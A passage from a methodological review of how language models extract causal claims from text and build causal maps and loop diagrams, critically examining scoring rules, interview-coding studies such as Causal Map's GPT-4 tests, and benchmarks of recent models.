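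Qwen did not always answer, and 4% of its results had the cause and effect swapped. Swaps matter more for a causal map than slightly wrong phrase boundaries because they make the arrow point the wrong way.

The best extractor on PubMedCausal was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, prompted with a few worked examples. Its most common error was to get only one of the cause and the effect right.

Kunle-John and colleagues report an F1 of 0.97 for claims within one sentence and 0.05 for claims that cross sentences, with 0.88 for explicit claims and 0.39 for implicit ones. These scores seem to measure how well the model labelled the type of a pair that it had already extracted correctly. They cannot measure how well it found pairs, because its overall exact-match F1 was only 0.24. The score of 0.05 is also based on only five pairs, and only 202 of the corpus's 6,491 pairs cross sentences, which is too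 few to establish how hard such claims are to extract.

### How much the matching rule decides

Suppose the reference coding says "high insulin level → an increased risk of endometrial cancer" and the model returns "higher insulin levels → endometrial cancer risk". This is a real answer from the PubMedCausal tests. Under an exact-match rule it scores zero. A rule based on shared words compares the two sets of words, A and B:

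overlap F1 = 2 × (words in both) / (words in A + words in B)

The causes have three words each and share one, which gives 2/6 = 0.33. The effects have six and three words and share three, which gives 6/9 = 0.67. The pair's score is the average, 0.50. Another kind of rule turns each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts the answer if the two lists are similar enough. That rule would probably give this answer full credit.

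The differences in published scores are just as large. Kunle-John and colleagues score every model under all three rules:

| Model and test | Exact match | Shared words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on PubMedCausal | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-7B on PubMedCausal | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned, on PubMedCausal | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuned, on CauseNet | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

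"Fine-tuned" means that the researchers trained an existing model further on labelled examples. The last row uses a different dataset, CauseNet, which contains claims that a program gathered from the web using fixed patterns. The Llama model was trained on PubMedCausal, where the coders marked long, complete phrases, but was tested here against a reference coding that followed different conventions. The same output received an F1 of 0.08, which makes the model look useless, and a score of 0.60, which makes it look about as good as the better models on medical text.

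The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. Qwen-7B scores higher than the fine-tuned Mistral-7B on exact match (0.14 to 0.10) but lower on similarity of meaning (0.43 to 0.58).

Lenient rules can miss a reversal in meaning. "A reduced risk of endometrial cancer" shares four of its six words with "an increased risk of endometrial cancer", an overlap of 0.67. The harmless shortening above got the same score. A scorer that uses shared words therefore needs a separate check on polarity.

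Scoring answers by similarity of meaning requires a cut-off. Anuyah and colleagues had people check 400 answers in each band of similarity. People accepted 99% of the answers with a similarity of at least 0.9, 72% of those between 0.8 and 0.9, and 62% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. Kunle-John and colleagues accept anything from 0.75 upwards. They measure similarity with a different program, so these percentages do not apply directly, but they may well be accepting many answers that a person would reject.

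Even with the matching rule fixed, a system's score depends on which sentences are counted. *Shrome at Touché* (Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar, 2026) describes an entry to a competition on causal claims in news sentences. During development, the system scored 0.59 by exact match and 0.78 by overlap on the same sentences. On the final test, its extraction score was 0.45 by the organizers' adjusted F1. When the organizers later rescored the same entries on causal sentences alone, its score rose to 0.73.

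How strict the rule should be depends on how the phrases will be used. Hagen and colleagues do not require exact boundaries in their Reddit project because a later step rewrites each phrase as a self-contained description. Most causal maps don't need exact boundaries either, because the coder replaces the original wording with a label. Exact match is far too strict for that purpose, and a more informative test is whether a person would give both phrases the same label.

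### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Norouzi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing causal claims*, show that about 740 labelled sentences can be enough to fine-tune a small model. They drew these from a set of 529 causal and 529 non-causal sentences collected from papers on human cooperation. One author did the initial labelling, and the whole team reviewed the 117 doubtful sentences.

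Of five fine-tuned models, BERT did best, with an F1 of 0.89 averaged over the causal and non-causal classes. Two relatives of BERT scored 0.88 and 0.87. Llama 2 and Mistral, generative models many times larger at seven billion parameters each, scored 0.80 and 0.77.

In this study, extra size didn't help when labelled data were scarce, at least for two models from 2023 and a method that adjusts only a small part of a large model. People sometimes cite the result as evidence that small trained models beat large prompted ones, but all five models were trained on the same sentences and the study included no prompted models.

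The test set was also half causal and half non-causal. BERT found 94% of the causal sentences and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. If 13% of sentences were causal, as in PubMedCausal, and the error rates stayed the same, only about 45% of the sentences BERT flagged would be causal.

PubMedCausal compares trained and prompted models directly, and on detection the trained PubMedBERT scored 0.74 to Llama's 0.41. But PubMedBERT had learned from 15,000 labelled passages how to spot causal claims and how rare they are in this corpus, whereas the prompted models had only instructions and at most a few examples. Some prompted models were at a further disadvantage because Kunle-John and colleagues ran the larger ones in compressed form and limited detection answers to 32 tokens (roughly 25 words), even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The token limit may well explain why asking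 for reasoning lowered Llama's score to 0.30, but it doesn't explain the 0.41, which came from a prompt that asked only for a 1 or a 0.

Fine-tuning did not reliably produce good results either. The best fine-tuned generative model scored 0.38 on detection. On extraction, fine-tuning lowered Mistral-7B's scores under all three matching rules. The team used the same light training setup for every model, so more careful training might have worked better.

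A trained model also learns the coding rules of one codebook. When Norouzi and colleagues trained BERT on 5,760 general sentences instead, its score on the social science test fell from 0.89 to 0.74. The model trained on social science scored only 0.65 on general text. Hagen and colleagues found that adding datasets with different coding rules made their Reddit system less effective. When tested on other datasets, PubMedBERT trained on PubMedCausal beat a version trained on the target dataset in two cases out of five and lost in the other three. This dependence on one codebook is the main argument for prompting.

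The two approaches also combine well. Kunle-John and colleagues suggest using a trained model to filter out non-causal text before a prompted model extracts the pairs. The filter has to favour recall, because the prompted model only receives the text that the filter keeps. Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar instead had GPT-5.4 write 2,433 extra training examples of denied causal claims, then trained small BERT models to tell assertions from denials. One model's F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.89 on development data, although part of the gain may come from a change in how they chose the final version. On the held-out test, the full system scored 0.82.

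It remains unclear from this evidence whether small trained models still beat the best prompted ones. *SERE* (2026), a paper on choosing examples for prompts, says that fine-tuned models do clearly better, but it cites a study from 2023. A limited search in December 2026 found no scores for current frontier models on PubMedCausal or the January benchmark. The nearest result was in *ClimateCause* (2026), which tested how well GPT-5.1 reasons about causal statements from climate reports, not how well it extracts them. That experiment's 34,303 requests cost about $16, according to the paper, so almost any research group should be able to afford a test of extraction.

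## Coding interviews into causal maps

To turn interviews into a causal map, a coder has to identify the causes and effects that speakers describe and label them consistently, even when speakers use different words for the same thing. Steve Powell and Gabriele Caldas Cabral tested GPT-4 on this task in *AI-assisted causal mapping*, a study that their company, Causal Map, announced in December 2025. The interviews came from a 2019 evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition programme, and expert analysts had already coded them by hand.

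### What influences what

Powell and Cabral asked the model to find each causal claim and record only what influences what. For every claim, it returned the statement number, a verbatim quote, a label for the cause and a label for the effect. It did not record how strong the effect was, and it did not record polarity separately, so "employment" and "unemployment" would be two different factors.

This follows from Causal Map's view that ordinary speakers rarely have variables in mind. In the company's working paper on this minimalist coding, one diary entry links eating less to feeling lethargic, and another reads "I started to eat adequately and was feeling more lively". A minimalist coder records two links with four different factors, so anyone studying food and energy in the diary has to connect the two links later. The working paper acknowledges that minimalist coding makes the first pass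 easy partly by leaving some of the difficulty until labels are merged.

The paper also says that people can easily agree on how to code about 90% of explicit causal claims this way. The hard cases include enabling conditions, obstacles and causes that work only in combination. The 90% is an estimate based on the company's long coding experience, and it covers only claims already recognised as causal. Trained coders of protest news and medical abstracts often disagreed about which statements were causal. Two coders of the diary might also disagree, because only the word "and" connects eating adequately with feeling lively, and the company's scoring criteria exclude events merely listed in sequence.

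### GPT-4 against the expert coding

GPT-4 coded 163 statements from three sources, about 15 pages in total. In the first variant, Powell and Cabral described the research context but provided no codebook, so the model made up its own labels. They then prompted it to revise its work in further passes. In the second variant, they gave it the 29 broad labels that the human coders had used most, and it added a more specific label to each.

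Human raters scored each link from 0 to 2 on four criteria: whether it named the right cause and effect, whether the text made a causal claim, whether the claim was factual and not hypothetical, and whether the arrow pointed the right way. Causal Map reports the share of links that scored 2 on all four. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Variant | Links | Full marks | Links with full marks |
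|---|---|---|---|
| No codebook | 180 | 84% | about 151 |
| 29 broad labels | 172 | 87% | about 150 |

The test cannot show whether a codebook improves accuracy. Accuracy was three points higher with the codebook, but the margin of error on that difference is about seven points, and each percentage has a sampling error of about plus or minus five points. The model produced almost the same number of fully correct links with and without the codebook, and the difference comes from about seven fewer faulty links with it.

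Even these margins are too narrow, because they treat the links as independent when they all come from three sources. Links from the same source are not independent, since someone who speaks in clear, complete sentences will be easier to code throughout. If only 2% of the variation in correctness came from differences between sources, the margin on each percentage would grow from about five points to about eight. Three sources are far too few to estimate the size of those differences.

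Full marks are a demanding standard, since a link loses them if a rater answers "not sure" on one criterion. In a March 2026 summary, Causal Map describes the errors as usually minor labelling discrepancies or noise, so many of the links that fall short may still be usable. However, the four criteria do not test whether the model used the same label for the same thing throughout. If it labelled one statement "received training" and the next "attended a course", the map could be fragmented even if every link had full marks. Causal Map names the choice and consistency of labels as a major source of variation.

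The rating was informal, and the people who designed the test work for the company that sells the software. Both facts make blind rating more important, though neither makes the percentages wrong. In a study by other researchers, *InsightFlow* (2026), five clinical trainees and practitioners rated causal graphs that a language model had drawn from patients' conversations, without knowing where the graphs came from. One of the six things they rated was how many of the links the dialogue supported.

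The interviews were also relatively easy to code, as Causal Map acknowledges. The evaluation used the Qualitative Impact Protocol, in which interviewers collect stories of change, and these stories are full of causal claims. Interviews with people who wander off the subject or contradict themselves would probably be harder to code. On the other hand, the model was GPT-4, which Causal Map already called outdated in its March summary, and a current model may well do better on the same statements.

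### Counting links does not measure recall

According to the March summary, the model had high recall because it found about as many valid links as the human experts and, in some transcripts, valid links that the experts had missed. But two coders can find the same number of links without finding the same links.

Powell and Cabral did not match the model's links to the human links one by one because there is no single correct number of causal claims in a text. One coder may split a claim that another keeps whole. A better test is still possible. A rater could go through the human links for each statement and check whether the model recorded the same claim at any level of detail, which would directly measure what the model missed.

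Causal Map generally responds to doubts about accuracy by describing the model as only a low-level assistant. The model lists claims with quotes, and a human analyst can check each one and remains responsible for the conclusions. This works well for the 13% to 16% of links that fell short of full marks, because an analyst could read 180 quotes in an afternoon, although a genuine quote can still accompany a wrong link. It works much less well for missed claims, which leave no quote to check. To find those, the analyst has to go back to the interviews, which is the work the software is supposed to save. Recall therefore matters more than precision for a tool used this way, but the study measured recall least well.

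### When an AI also conducts the interviews

In a study published earlier in 2025, *A workflow for collecting and understanding stories at scale*, the company's researchers Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan automated the interviews as well. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in September, October and November 2023, inviting about 50 each time. The workers chatted for up to 19 minutes with Qualia, an interviewing program that uses OpenAI's models. It asked them about the main problems facing the United States and their causes, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. This produced 163 interviews, which is coincidentally also the number of statements in the other study.

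The researchers instructed Qualia to end each interview by summarising it and asking the worker to check the summary. Workers raised no objection in 128 interviews and asked for a change or expressed dissatisfaction in seven. Powell and colleagues take the lack of objections as a rough sign that the interview had captured what the person meant, but paid workers have little reason to prolong a task by correcting a summary.

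GPT-4 then coded each transcript, about a page long, without a codebook. It gave each factor a two-part label such as "economic stress; no money to pay bills", and the researchers rejected any link whose quote did not match the transcript. They used software to group labels with similar meanings and adjusted some group names by hand. Preparing and running the interviews took them about eight hours, and writing the coding instructions and validating the results took another five. They paid OpenAI about $40 for the interviews and $20 for the coding.

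Caldas Cabral checked the 1,024 links against the same four criteria. Only 65% received full marks, and 72% lost at most one point. More than a quarter lost two or more points, which seems too many to attribute to minor discrepancies.

The team also estimated that the transcripts contained 1,154 links. They compare this with the model's 1,024 links to get a recall of 89%, but note that this figure includes the model's incorrect links. Removing those gives a more useful estimate:

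| Links counted as correct | Number | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks only | about 666 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| At most one point lost | about 737 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These recall figures assume that each correct link matches a different one of the 1,154. Duplicates would lower recall. Even without duplicates, the model missed or seriously miscoded at least a third of the claims by this estimate.

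Powell and colleagues describe the results of the validation study, then forthcoming, as similar. But 84% is 19 points higher than 65%, a gap too large to be sampling error in the links alone. In the validation study, the model coded one statement at a time instead of a whole transcript, and it revised its work, which the researchers say improves accuracy substantially. Trained evaluators also conducted the interviews, asking people about their own lives. Because these conditions all changed at once, nobody can tell which change mattered most. An evaluator planning to code new interviews with GPT-4 should not assume that 84% is the more relevant figure.

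The researchers consider the coding good enough to sketch how a group of people see a problem, but not for high-stakes evaluations without manual correction. They found no sign of systematic errors, except that the model made more mistakes on claims that human analysts also found difficult. The company has since used the same combination of AI interviewer and automated coding with students. Cabral, Copestake and Powell (2025), in *Using AI to facilitate feedback on the learning experiences of doctoral students*, report a trial with eleven people at the University of Bath and conclude that it could make student feedback cheaper to collect on a larger scale.

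### Why overview maps look alike

In the validation study, the detailed maps made by GPT-4 and by the human experts differed considerably. Powell and Cabral then simplified both by replacing the specific labels with the broad ones and keeping only the most frequent factors and links. The simplified maps looked broadly similar and, according to Causal Map's March summary, showed the same overall causal pattern.

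Comparing maps in this way makes sense because evaluators usually report a simplified map, and simplification removes many scattered errors. If the map keeps only links that at least two sources mention, a mistake in one interview disappears unless the model makes the same mistake in another. But consistent mistakes remain. For example, a model that treats every "and then" as "and so" will repeat some false links often enough to put them on the overview map.

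Simplifying maps also makes them look more alike, whether or not they are accurate, because maps with few factors have less room to differ. When the model works from the 29 broad labels, some of the similarity comes from the labels themselves, which were taken from the human coding. Judging similarity by eye adds further uncertainty. A stronger test would add an overview map by a second team of analysts and count how many of the main links all three maps share.

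One remaining difference deserves more attention than Causal Map gives it. The model tended to use the label "received training" where the human coders preferred "increased knowledge". Both may be reasonable readings of the text, as the March summary says, but people may not gain knowledge from the training a programme provides. An arrow from "received training" to better harvests credits the programme, while an arrow from "increased knowledge" leaves open where the knowledge came from, which can be the main question in an evaluation.

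The overview map of American problems has 11 factors and covers only 42% of the claims that GPT-4 recorded. It puts both "military strengthening" and "military weakening" under "International conflict", because the grouping method treats labels on the same subject as similar even when they are opposites. It also shows economic stress as a cause of itself, because 46 people each linked two different economic problems that the broad label merges. A map like this gives a fair idea of what people talked about, but is much less informative about which direction they thought the effects went.

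### Tests by other groups

Jalali and Akhavan (2024), in *Integrating AI language models in qualitative research*, gave GPT-4 more than 40 interviews from their earlier study of obesity prevention and asked it for variables, links and feedback loops. GPT-4 listed 31 loops, many of them overlapping. Some involved employees' participation, which the original diagram had left out because it focused on managers. GPT-4 missed the gradual erosion of a programme after its introduction, which was central to the original diagram's account of maintenance. Jalali and Akhavan report no precision or recall.

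They also say that the model reversed the direction of change in one loop. The passage they quote says that time pressure reduces participation, and then that participation improves health and energy, which eases time pressure. Each link has the right polarity, so the explanation would not put a wrong arrow on the map, though it is awkward because it switches from a bad trend to a good one halfway round. A more serious problem is that their prompt allowed the model to link variables from different parts of the interviews, which makes it more likely to produce chains that no interviewee described.

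A newer paper, *Designing Computational Tools for Exploring Causal Relationships in Qualitative Data* (Meng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), is the closest independent counterpart to the validation study and has a proper measure of recall. It presents QualCausal, an open-source program built on GPT-4.1. The program picks out relevant phrases, then asks the model whether, for each pair of phrases in a passage, the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. The researchers tested it on 20 short answers from interviews about the stigma of mental illness.

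Two researchers coded the answers independently, and their positive specific agreement on the causal links was 0.92. This measure equals the F1 of one person's links against the other's. The program returned 67 links, of which 54 matched the 65 in the reference coding. That gives a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.82, so the program agreed less with the reference than the two researchers agreed with each other. With so few links, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. When the program linked the right two phrases, it pointed the arrow the right way in 54 of 55 cases.

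Meng and colleagues also tried an older method that searches for causal words and fixed sentence patterns. It found 7 of the 65 links. People answering interview questions evidently express much of their causal reasoning without words such as "because", which gives a prompted model a large advantage over a method that searches for them.

The program did worse at categorizing phrases. It correctly sorted 68 of 96 (71%) into four categories from a theory of stigma, such as beliefs about a person and emotional reactions to them. If its errors were independent, it would categorize both ends of a link correctly only about half the time. Results should be better in practice, because the researchers gave it definitions but no examples, and users can correct the categories. But it had only four categories to choose from, and a typical codebook has dozens.

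Meng and colleagues then asked 15 researchers to try the program. One admitted that they stopped looking at the original text once the program had extracted the phrases. This weakens the argument that human analysts will catch the errors. A list of quotes lets analysts check the program's work, but it may also make them less likely to read the parts of an interview that the list leaves out.

*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that used spoken transcripts, though it did not concern causal claims. The researchers recorded people talking through an arithmetic puzzle and had models code each transcript as a graph of the steps the person tried. Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts in the same way. The team measured how many changes it would take to turn one coder's graph into another's. All seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet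 and DeepSeek V3, agreed with the humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the best came close.

Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the savings that come with the difference in accuracy. The human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 transcripts. At that rate, all 4,947 would take 816 hours. Claude coded the full set in under two hours for $74. Since the human baseline took each coder only about one working day, most groups that code interviews with a model could collect a human baseline too.

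## Rebuilding causal diagrams from whole documents

A model can get most of the links right and still produce an unusable diagram. If it has a 60% chance of finding each link, independently of the others, it will recover a whole four-link feedback loop only 13% of the time. This matters most to system dynamics modellers, who use feedback loops to explain how a company or a fishery behaves and often build a simulation from the diagram.

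### What a diagram needs besides links

In 1968 Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, described a growing firm in a sentence that illustrates most of the difficulties of rebuilding a causal diagram from text. Orders booked increase the backlog, the backlog increases the delivery delay, and the delay makes the product less attractive, which reduces the order rate. A coder has to decide that "orders booked" and "order rate" are the same factor. If the coder treats them as separate, the diagram shows a chain instead of a feedback loop. In a long document, the two names may be thirty pages apart.

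The polarities also have to be right, because together they determine what a loop does. A loop with an even number of negative links (or none) amplifies a change and is called reinforcing, while one with an odd number counteracts a change and is called balancing. Forrester's loop has one negative link, from delay to attractiveness, so a surge in orders eventually slows further orders. The early version of the System Dynamics Bot that marked the link from attractiveness to orders as negative got only one of the four signs wrong, but that turned the balancing loop into a reinforcing one, in which slow deliveries bring in ever more orders.

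Another kind of error is the shortcut, an arrow that skips a middle factor. In Forrester's account, long delays lead the firm to order more capacity, and those orders raise production capacity. The bot recorded this chain but also added a redundant arrow straight from delay to capacity. Link-by-link scoring counts that arrow as one small mistake, but in the diagram it creates a second balancing loop, and a simulation that included both loops would count the same effect twice. A coder should draw the direct arrow only if the text claims an effect that bypasses the middle factor. Dropping the middle factor and keeping only the shortcut preserves the gist but hides the step at which a manager could intervene.

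People make these mistakes too. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation*, Liu and Keith say that common errors in diagrams made by hand include combining too much into one factor and mislabelling a loop's polarity.

### What the System Dynamics Bot recovered

In 2024, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues published the best-known early test, which used GPT-4 Turbo. Their program prompts the model for causal links, with a reason and a supporting passage for each. The program then merges variable names and checks for wrong polarities and open loops.

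For the first experiment, they collected 20 published texts that came with diagrams. The texts were 19 to 470 words long, far shorter than a report or a paper. They deleted the phrase "feedback loop" from the texts so that the bot could not use it as a clue. On average, the bot found 59% of the links and 66% of the loops in each published diagram.

Its results were worse on large diagrams. The published counts add up to 67 of 104 links found (64%) in the 13 diagrams with up to 12 links, and 63 of 141 (45%) in the seven with 17 or more. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues write that it found at least 70% of the links in half of the cases, but by their figures it did so in only five of the 20.

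The bot found a larger share of loops than of links, so its misses were probably not independent. If they had been, it would have found a smaller share of loops, because one missed link is enough to break a loop. An author who explains a diagram usually describes the main loop in the text and leaves side links to the picture, and the bot's follow-up question about open loops adds some of the missing links. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues say that most of the links the bot missed do not appear in the text at all. If so, a careful human coder who recorded only what the text says would have missed them too.

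Both percentages are recall, and the bot's precision can't be determined from the published figures. With a recall of 0.59, F1 would be 0.71 if precision were 0.90, but 0.54 if precision were 0.50.

The second experiment is closer to ordinary coding. Thirty people who were not system dynamics experts responded in writing to a description of a complex environmental problem. Three modellers coded the responses independently and settled their differences. The bot found an average of 56% of their links. It found none in five responses, although the modellers had recorded between one and nine in each. In the other 25 it found 106 of 171 links, or 62%. A user could easily catch the complete failures by checking every response in which the bot finds no links.

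The bot and the modellers also appeared to agree well on loops, matching in 25 of the 30 responses. This is how the cases divide:

| | Bot found no loop | Bot found a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Modellers found no loop | 23 | 2 |
| Modellers found a loop | 3 | 2 |

A program that always answered "no loop" would also have been right on 25 of the 30 responses. The agreement expected by chance is (25 × 26 + 5 × 4) / 900 = 0.74, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.35. The bot found a loop in two of the five responses where the modellers did, and reported a loop in two responses where they did not. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues acknowledge that the high agreement comes mostly from responses without loops. Five responses with loops are too few to estimate how well the bot detects loops.

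### Opposite names and opposite signs

Hosseinichimeh and colleagues found no polarity errors in the final output for their 50 texts, which suggests that the bot's separate polarity check was useful. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) developed a successor called sd-ai, described in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, that makes a single request to the model and omits that check. They also dropped the search for similar names, partly because users can edit the diagram between requests.

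In a test of 11 models on 24 short descriptions whose factors had invented names, GPT-4o found every link and added none, but it failed 14 of the descriptions, always by marking a positive link as negative. The errors came from sentences of the form "the less X there is, the fewer Y there are", where the link is positive because both factors fall together. The newer GPT-4.5-preview and o1 made no errors, so the problem with this kind of sentence appears to depend on the model and to be solvable.

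Polarity also depends on what the coder names a factor. In *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling* (Winter Simulation Conference), Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three textbook stories, each illustrating an "archetype", a pattern of loops that recurs in many systems. In one, Fixes That Fail, a business borrows to cover a cash shortage, and the interest payments make the shortage worse.

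With one prompt, GPT-4o called a factor "cash availability" where the textbook has "cash shortage". Borrowing reduces a shortage but increases availability, so that link's polarity changed, as did the polarity of other links to or from the factor. Link recall was only 25%, even though the diagram described the same causal relationships and had the right loops. Replacing a factor with its opposite reverses the sign of every link into or out of it. A loop that passes through the factor once contains two such links, and reversing both doesn't change whether its number of negative links is even or odd, so the loop's polarity stays the same. Scorers comparing polarities should therefore look for opposite names first and reverse the affected signs.

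Botello and colleagues tried five prompts, starting with a plain request. The last one told the model to reason through the whole task and supplied the definitions and structures of the archetypes. Matching against the textbook's links gave these F1 scores:

| Story | Plain prompt | Prompt with archetypes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes That Fail | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Limits to Success | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 0.17 | 0.18 |

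The model's instructions included the structure of Fixes That Fail, so it mainly had to match the story to that structure and fill in the names, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Someone coding a real report rarely knows which pattern it follows, if any.

The bottom row is harder to interpret. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o found every factor in the Tragedy of the Commons, but its links matched only two of the textbook's 13. When the researchers judged the diagrams by eye, they gave full marks for direction and polarity in all 15 runs, though not for completeness or overall structure. Apparently the model drew sensible links between the right factors, but most of them were not in the textbook. The researchers' measure of loop structure can instead be too lenient. It compares only the numbers of reinforcing and balancing loops, so a diagram with one wrong loop of each type can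 get full marks.

### Comparing what the maps predict

Another way to compare two diagrams is to run them and see whether they behave alike. A fuzzy cognitive map is a causal map whose links have weights between −1 and 1. The sign of the weight is the polarity, and its size is the strength of the claimed effect. Each factor has a value between 0 (inactive) and 1 (active), which changes from one step to the next:

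C_j(t + 1) = Φ( Σ_i C_i(t) × w_ij )

Here C_i(t) is the value of factor i at step t, w_ij is the weight of the link from i to j, and Φ maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1. After enough steps, the values often stop changing or settle into a repeating cycle.

Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro build such a map from a paragraph about AI hallucinations and online misinformation. The model listed the nouns, kept those that could rise or fall, and then checked the pairs for causal claims, supporting each link with a quotation. Its map had five factors and six links, while a person's map of the same paragraph had four factors and five links. When started from similar values, both maps settled into the same two-step cycle on the factors they shared, in which hallucinations spread misinformation, and AI systems train on that misinformation and hallucinate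 again.

The shared cycle is weak evidence that the maps agree. A map with only two links, a positive one from hallucinations to misinformation and a positive one back, can produce it when Φ rounds to 0 or 1. If only hallucinations are active at the start, only misinformation is active at the next step, then only hallucinations, and so on. Two maps can therefore share the cycle because they both contain this loop, even if they disagree about everything else. Panda and colleagues do not compare the maps link by link.

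They also describe the link from "lack of citations" to "difficulty discerning truth" as negative. By their own definition it should be positive, since a greater lack of citations makes the truth harder to discern. The person had named the factor "ChatGPT citations", the opposite concept, and its link to difficulty would be negative. This is the same problem as in the cash example, except that here the sign is also wrong.

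The paragraph comes from an essay on AI by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors, and Panda and colleagues also mapped the whole essay. With the same detailed instructions, Gemini produced 15 factors and GPT-4.1 produced 20. The combined map has 24 factors, so only 11 came from both models. Panda and colleagues have no human map of the essay, so it is unclear whether two people would share more.

### Newer models and growing diagrams

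Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran 53 tests on models from 2025 and early 2026. A model passed a test only if its whole answer met the requirements. In 24 of the tests, the model had to produce a diagram from a short passage, and in eight others it had to update an existing diagram using a new passage. The table gives the number of passes for each model's best set-up. The last three models listed ran on a desktop workstation and the others through commercial services.

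| Model | New diagram (of 24) | Update (of 8) | All tests (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 24 | 8 | 45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 8 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 6 | 43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23 | 1 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22 | 4 | 37 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 23 | 0 | 34 |

Good models now rarely fail on short, clear passages. Leitch reports that one of the 24 passages was unusually hard for all the models, though some passed it in their best set-up. Its causal chain runs through a middle factor that the text implies but never names. To pass, a model has to infer that factor rather than record only what the text states. Under a codebook that allows only stated factors, an arrow directly from the first factor to the last would be the better answer.

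The update tests matter for long documents because one obvious way to code a report is to add to the diagram chapter by chapter. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues proposed a similar method, splitting the text and merging the results, after their bot struggled with longer passages. According to Leitch, the workstation models tended to drop old links while inventing new ones to close loops that the new passage only hinted at. Over a whole report, these errors would gradually replace links from the early chapters with guesses.

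However, the lowest update scores are poor evidence of the models' ability. All of Qwen's update tests timed out. Kimi could take in only about 16,000 tokens (roughly 12,000 words) at once, but the update prompts were up to 40,000 tokens long. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed all eight tests, so the task is feasible.

Researchers differ on whether to show the model worked examples. Liu and Keith found that examples helped. Schoenberg and colleagues removed them from the prompt they had inherited from the bot because details from the examples leaked into new diagrams. In Leitch's tests, Kimi did 13 percentage points better without examples, apparently because, when given them, it copied their causal pattern even where the passage did not fit. This is a serious fault when recording claims, since the copied link comes from a different text. Coders who use examples should at least check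 whether any factors from the examples appear in the output.

Running the same prompt several times can also expose unstable links. *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a method that rates each link by how often it recurs and compares the results with an expert diagram of power outage risk. But the model works from a short description or a list of factors, so a link may recur because the model learned it in training. Recurrence would be better evidence of what a text says if the model also had to give a supporting passage for the link in every run.

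### Diagrams behind 292 research papers

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested models on documents of realistic length. They searched two open-access publishers for papers with causal loop diagrams and kept 292 that had one main diagram. The average text is about 40,000 characters long, and the average diagram has 25 factors and 37 links. The largest diagram has 140 factors.

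Twenty economics students copied the diagrams into lists of arrows, without polarities. A second person copied 37 of the diagrams again and agreed almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98 on the links. This shows that the students could read a picture reliably, but not that two people who read only the text would draw the same diagram.

The researchers then used one model to remove figures, citations and appendices, and another to remove passages that explicitly described the diagram, such as a list of its variables. Otherwise the tested models could have copied the answer from those passages. Removing them also makes the test different from ordinary coding, where they would be the best evidence of what a paper's authors think. Each tested model received the remaining text and the number of factors to use, because a diagram with five broad factors and one with fifty narrow ones can both be right.

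#### How the judge model graded a diagram

Exact name matching would have marked almost every answer wrong, so Saklad and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek V3.2, as a judge. For each factor and link in a model's answer, the judge looked for a counterpart in the published diagram and, separately, for support in the text. It labelled how strong the match was, how close the meanings were, and whether the answer was broader or narrower than its counterpart. For example, "agricultural output" in place of "total grain output" would be a broader match and could earn partial credit. Saklad and colleagues converted the labels to scores between 0 and 1 and used the higher of the diagram and text scores to calculate precision.

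Recall was measured only against the published diagram. The judge graded how well the answer captured each factor and link, and gave more weight to those it rated as central. The overall F1 combines factors and links. Saklad and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts all matches equally, regardless of closeness or importance, and gives no credit for links that appear only in the text.

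| Model | Overall F1 | Link precision | Link recall | Strict link F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.853 | 0.305 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.510 | 0.804 | 0.309 | 0.253 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.501 | 0.865 | 0.281 | 0.275 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.493 | 0.808 | 0.274 | 0.260 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.471 | 0.778 | 0.253 | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.469 | 0.818 | 0.255 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.460 | 0.773 | 0.231 | 0.226 |
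| QwQ 32B | 0.432 | 0.730 | 0.209 | 0.213 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.386 | 0.686 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.615 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The best recovered about 30% of the links in the published diagrams, and its strict link F1 was also about 0.30.

Despite the low strict score, the judge found some support for 88% of Claude Opus 4.5's links. Only 33% matched a link in the published diagram. The 88% seems to include some links that the judge found only in the diagram, so the share with support in the text is probably a little lower. Even so, most of the unmatched links were claims that the judge thought the paper made or implied but its authors had left out of their diagram. A coder recording what the paper says would be right to include these claims, although a modeller trying to recover the authors' diagram would not want them.

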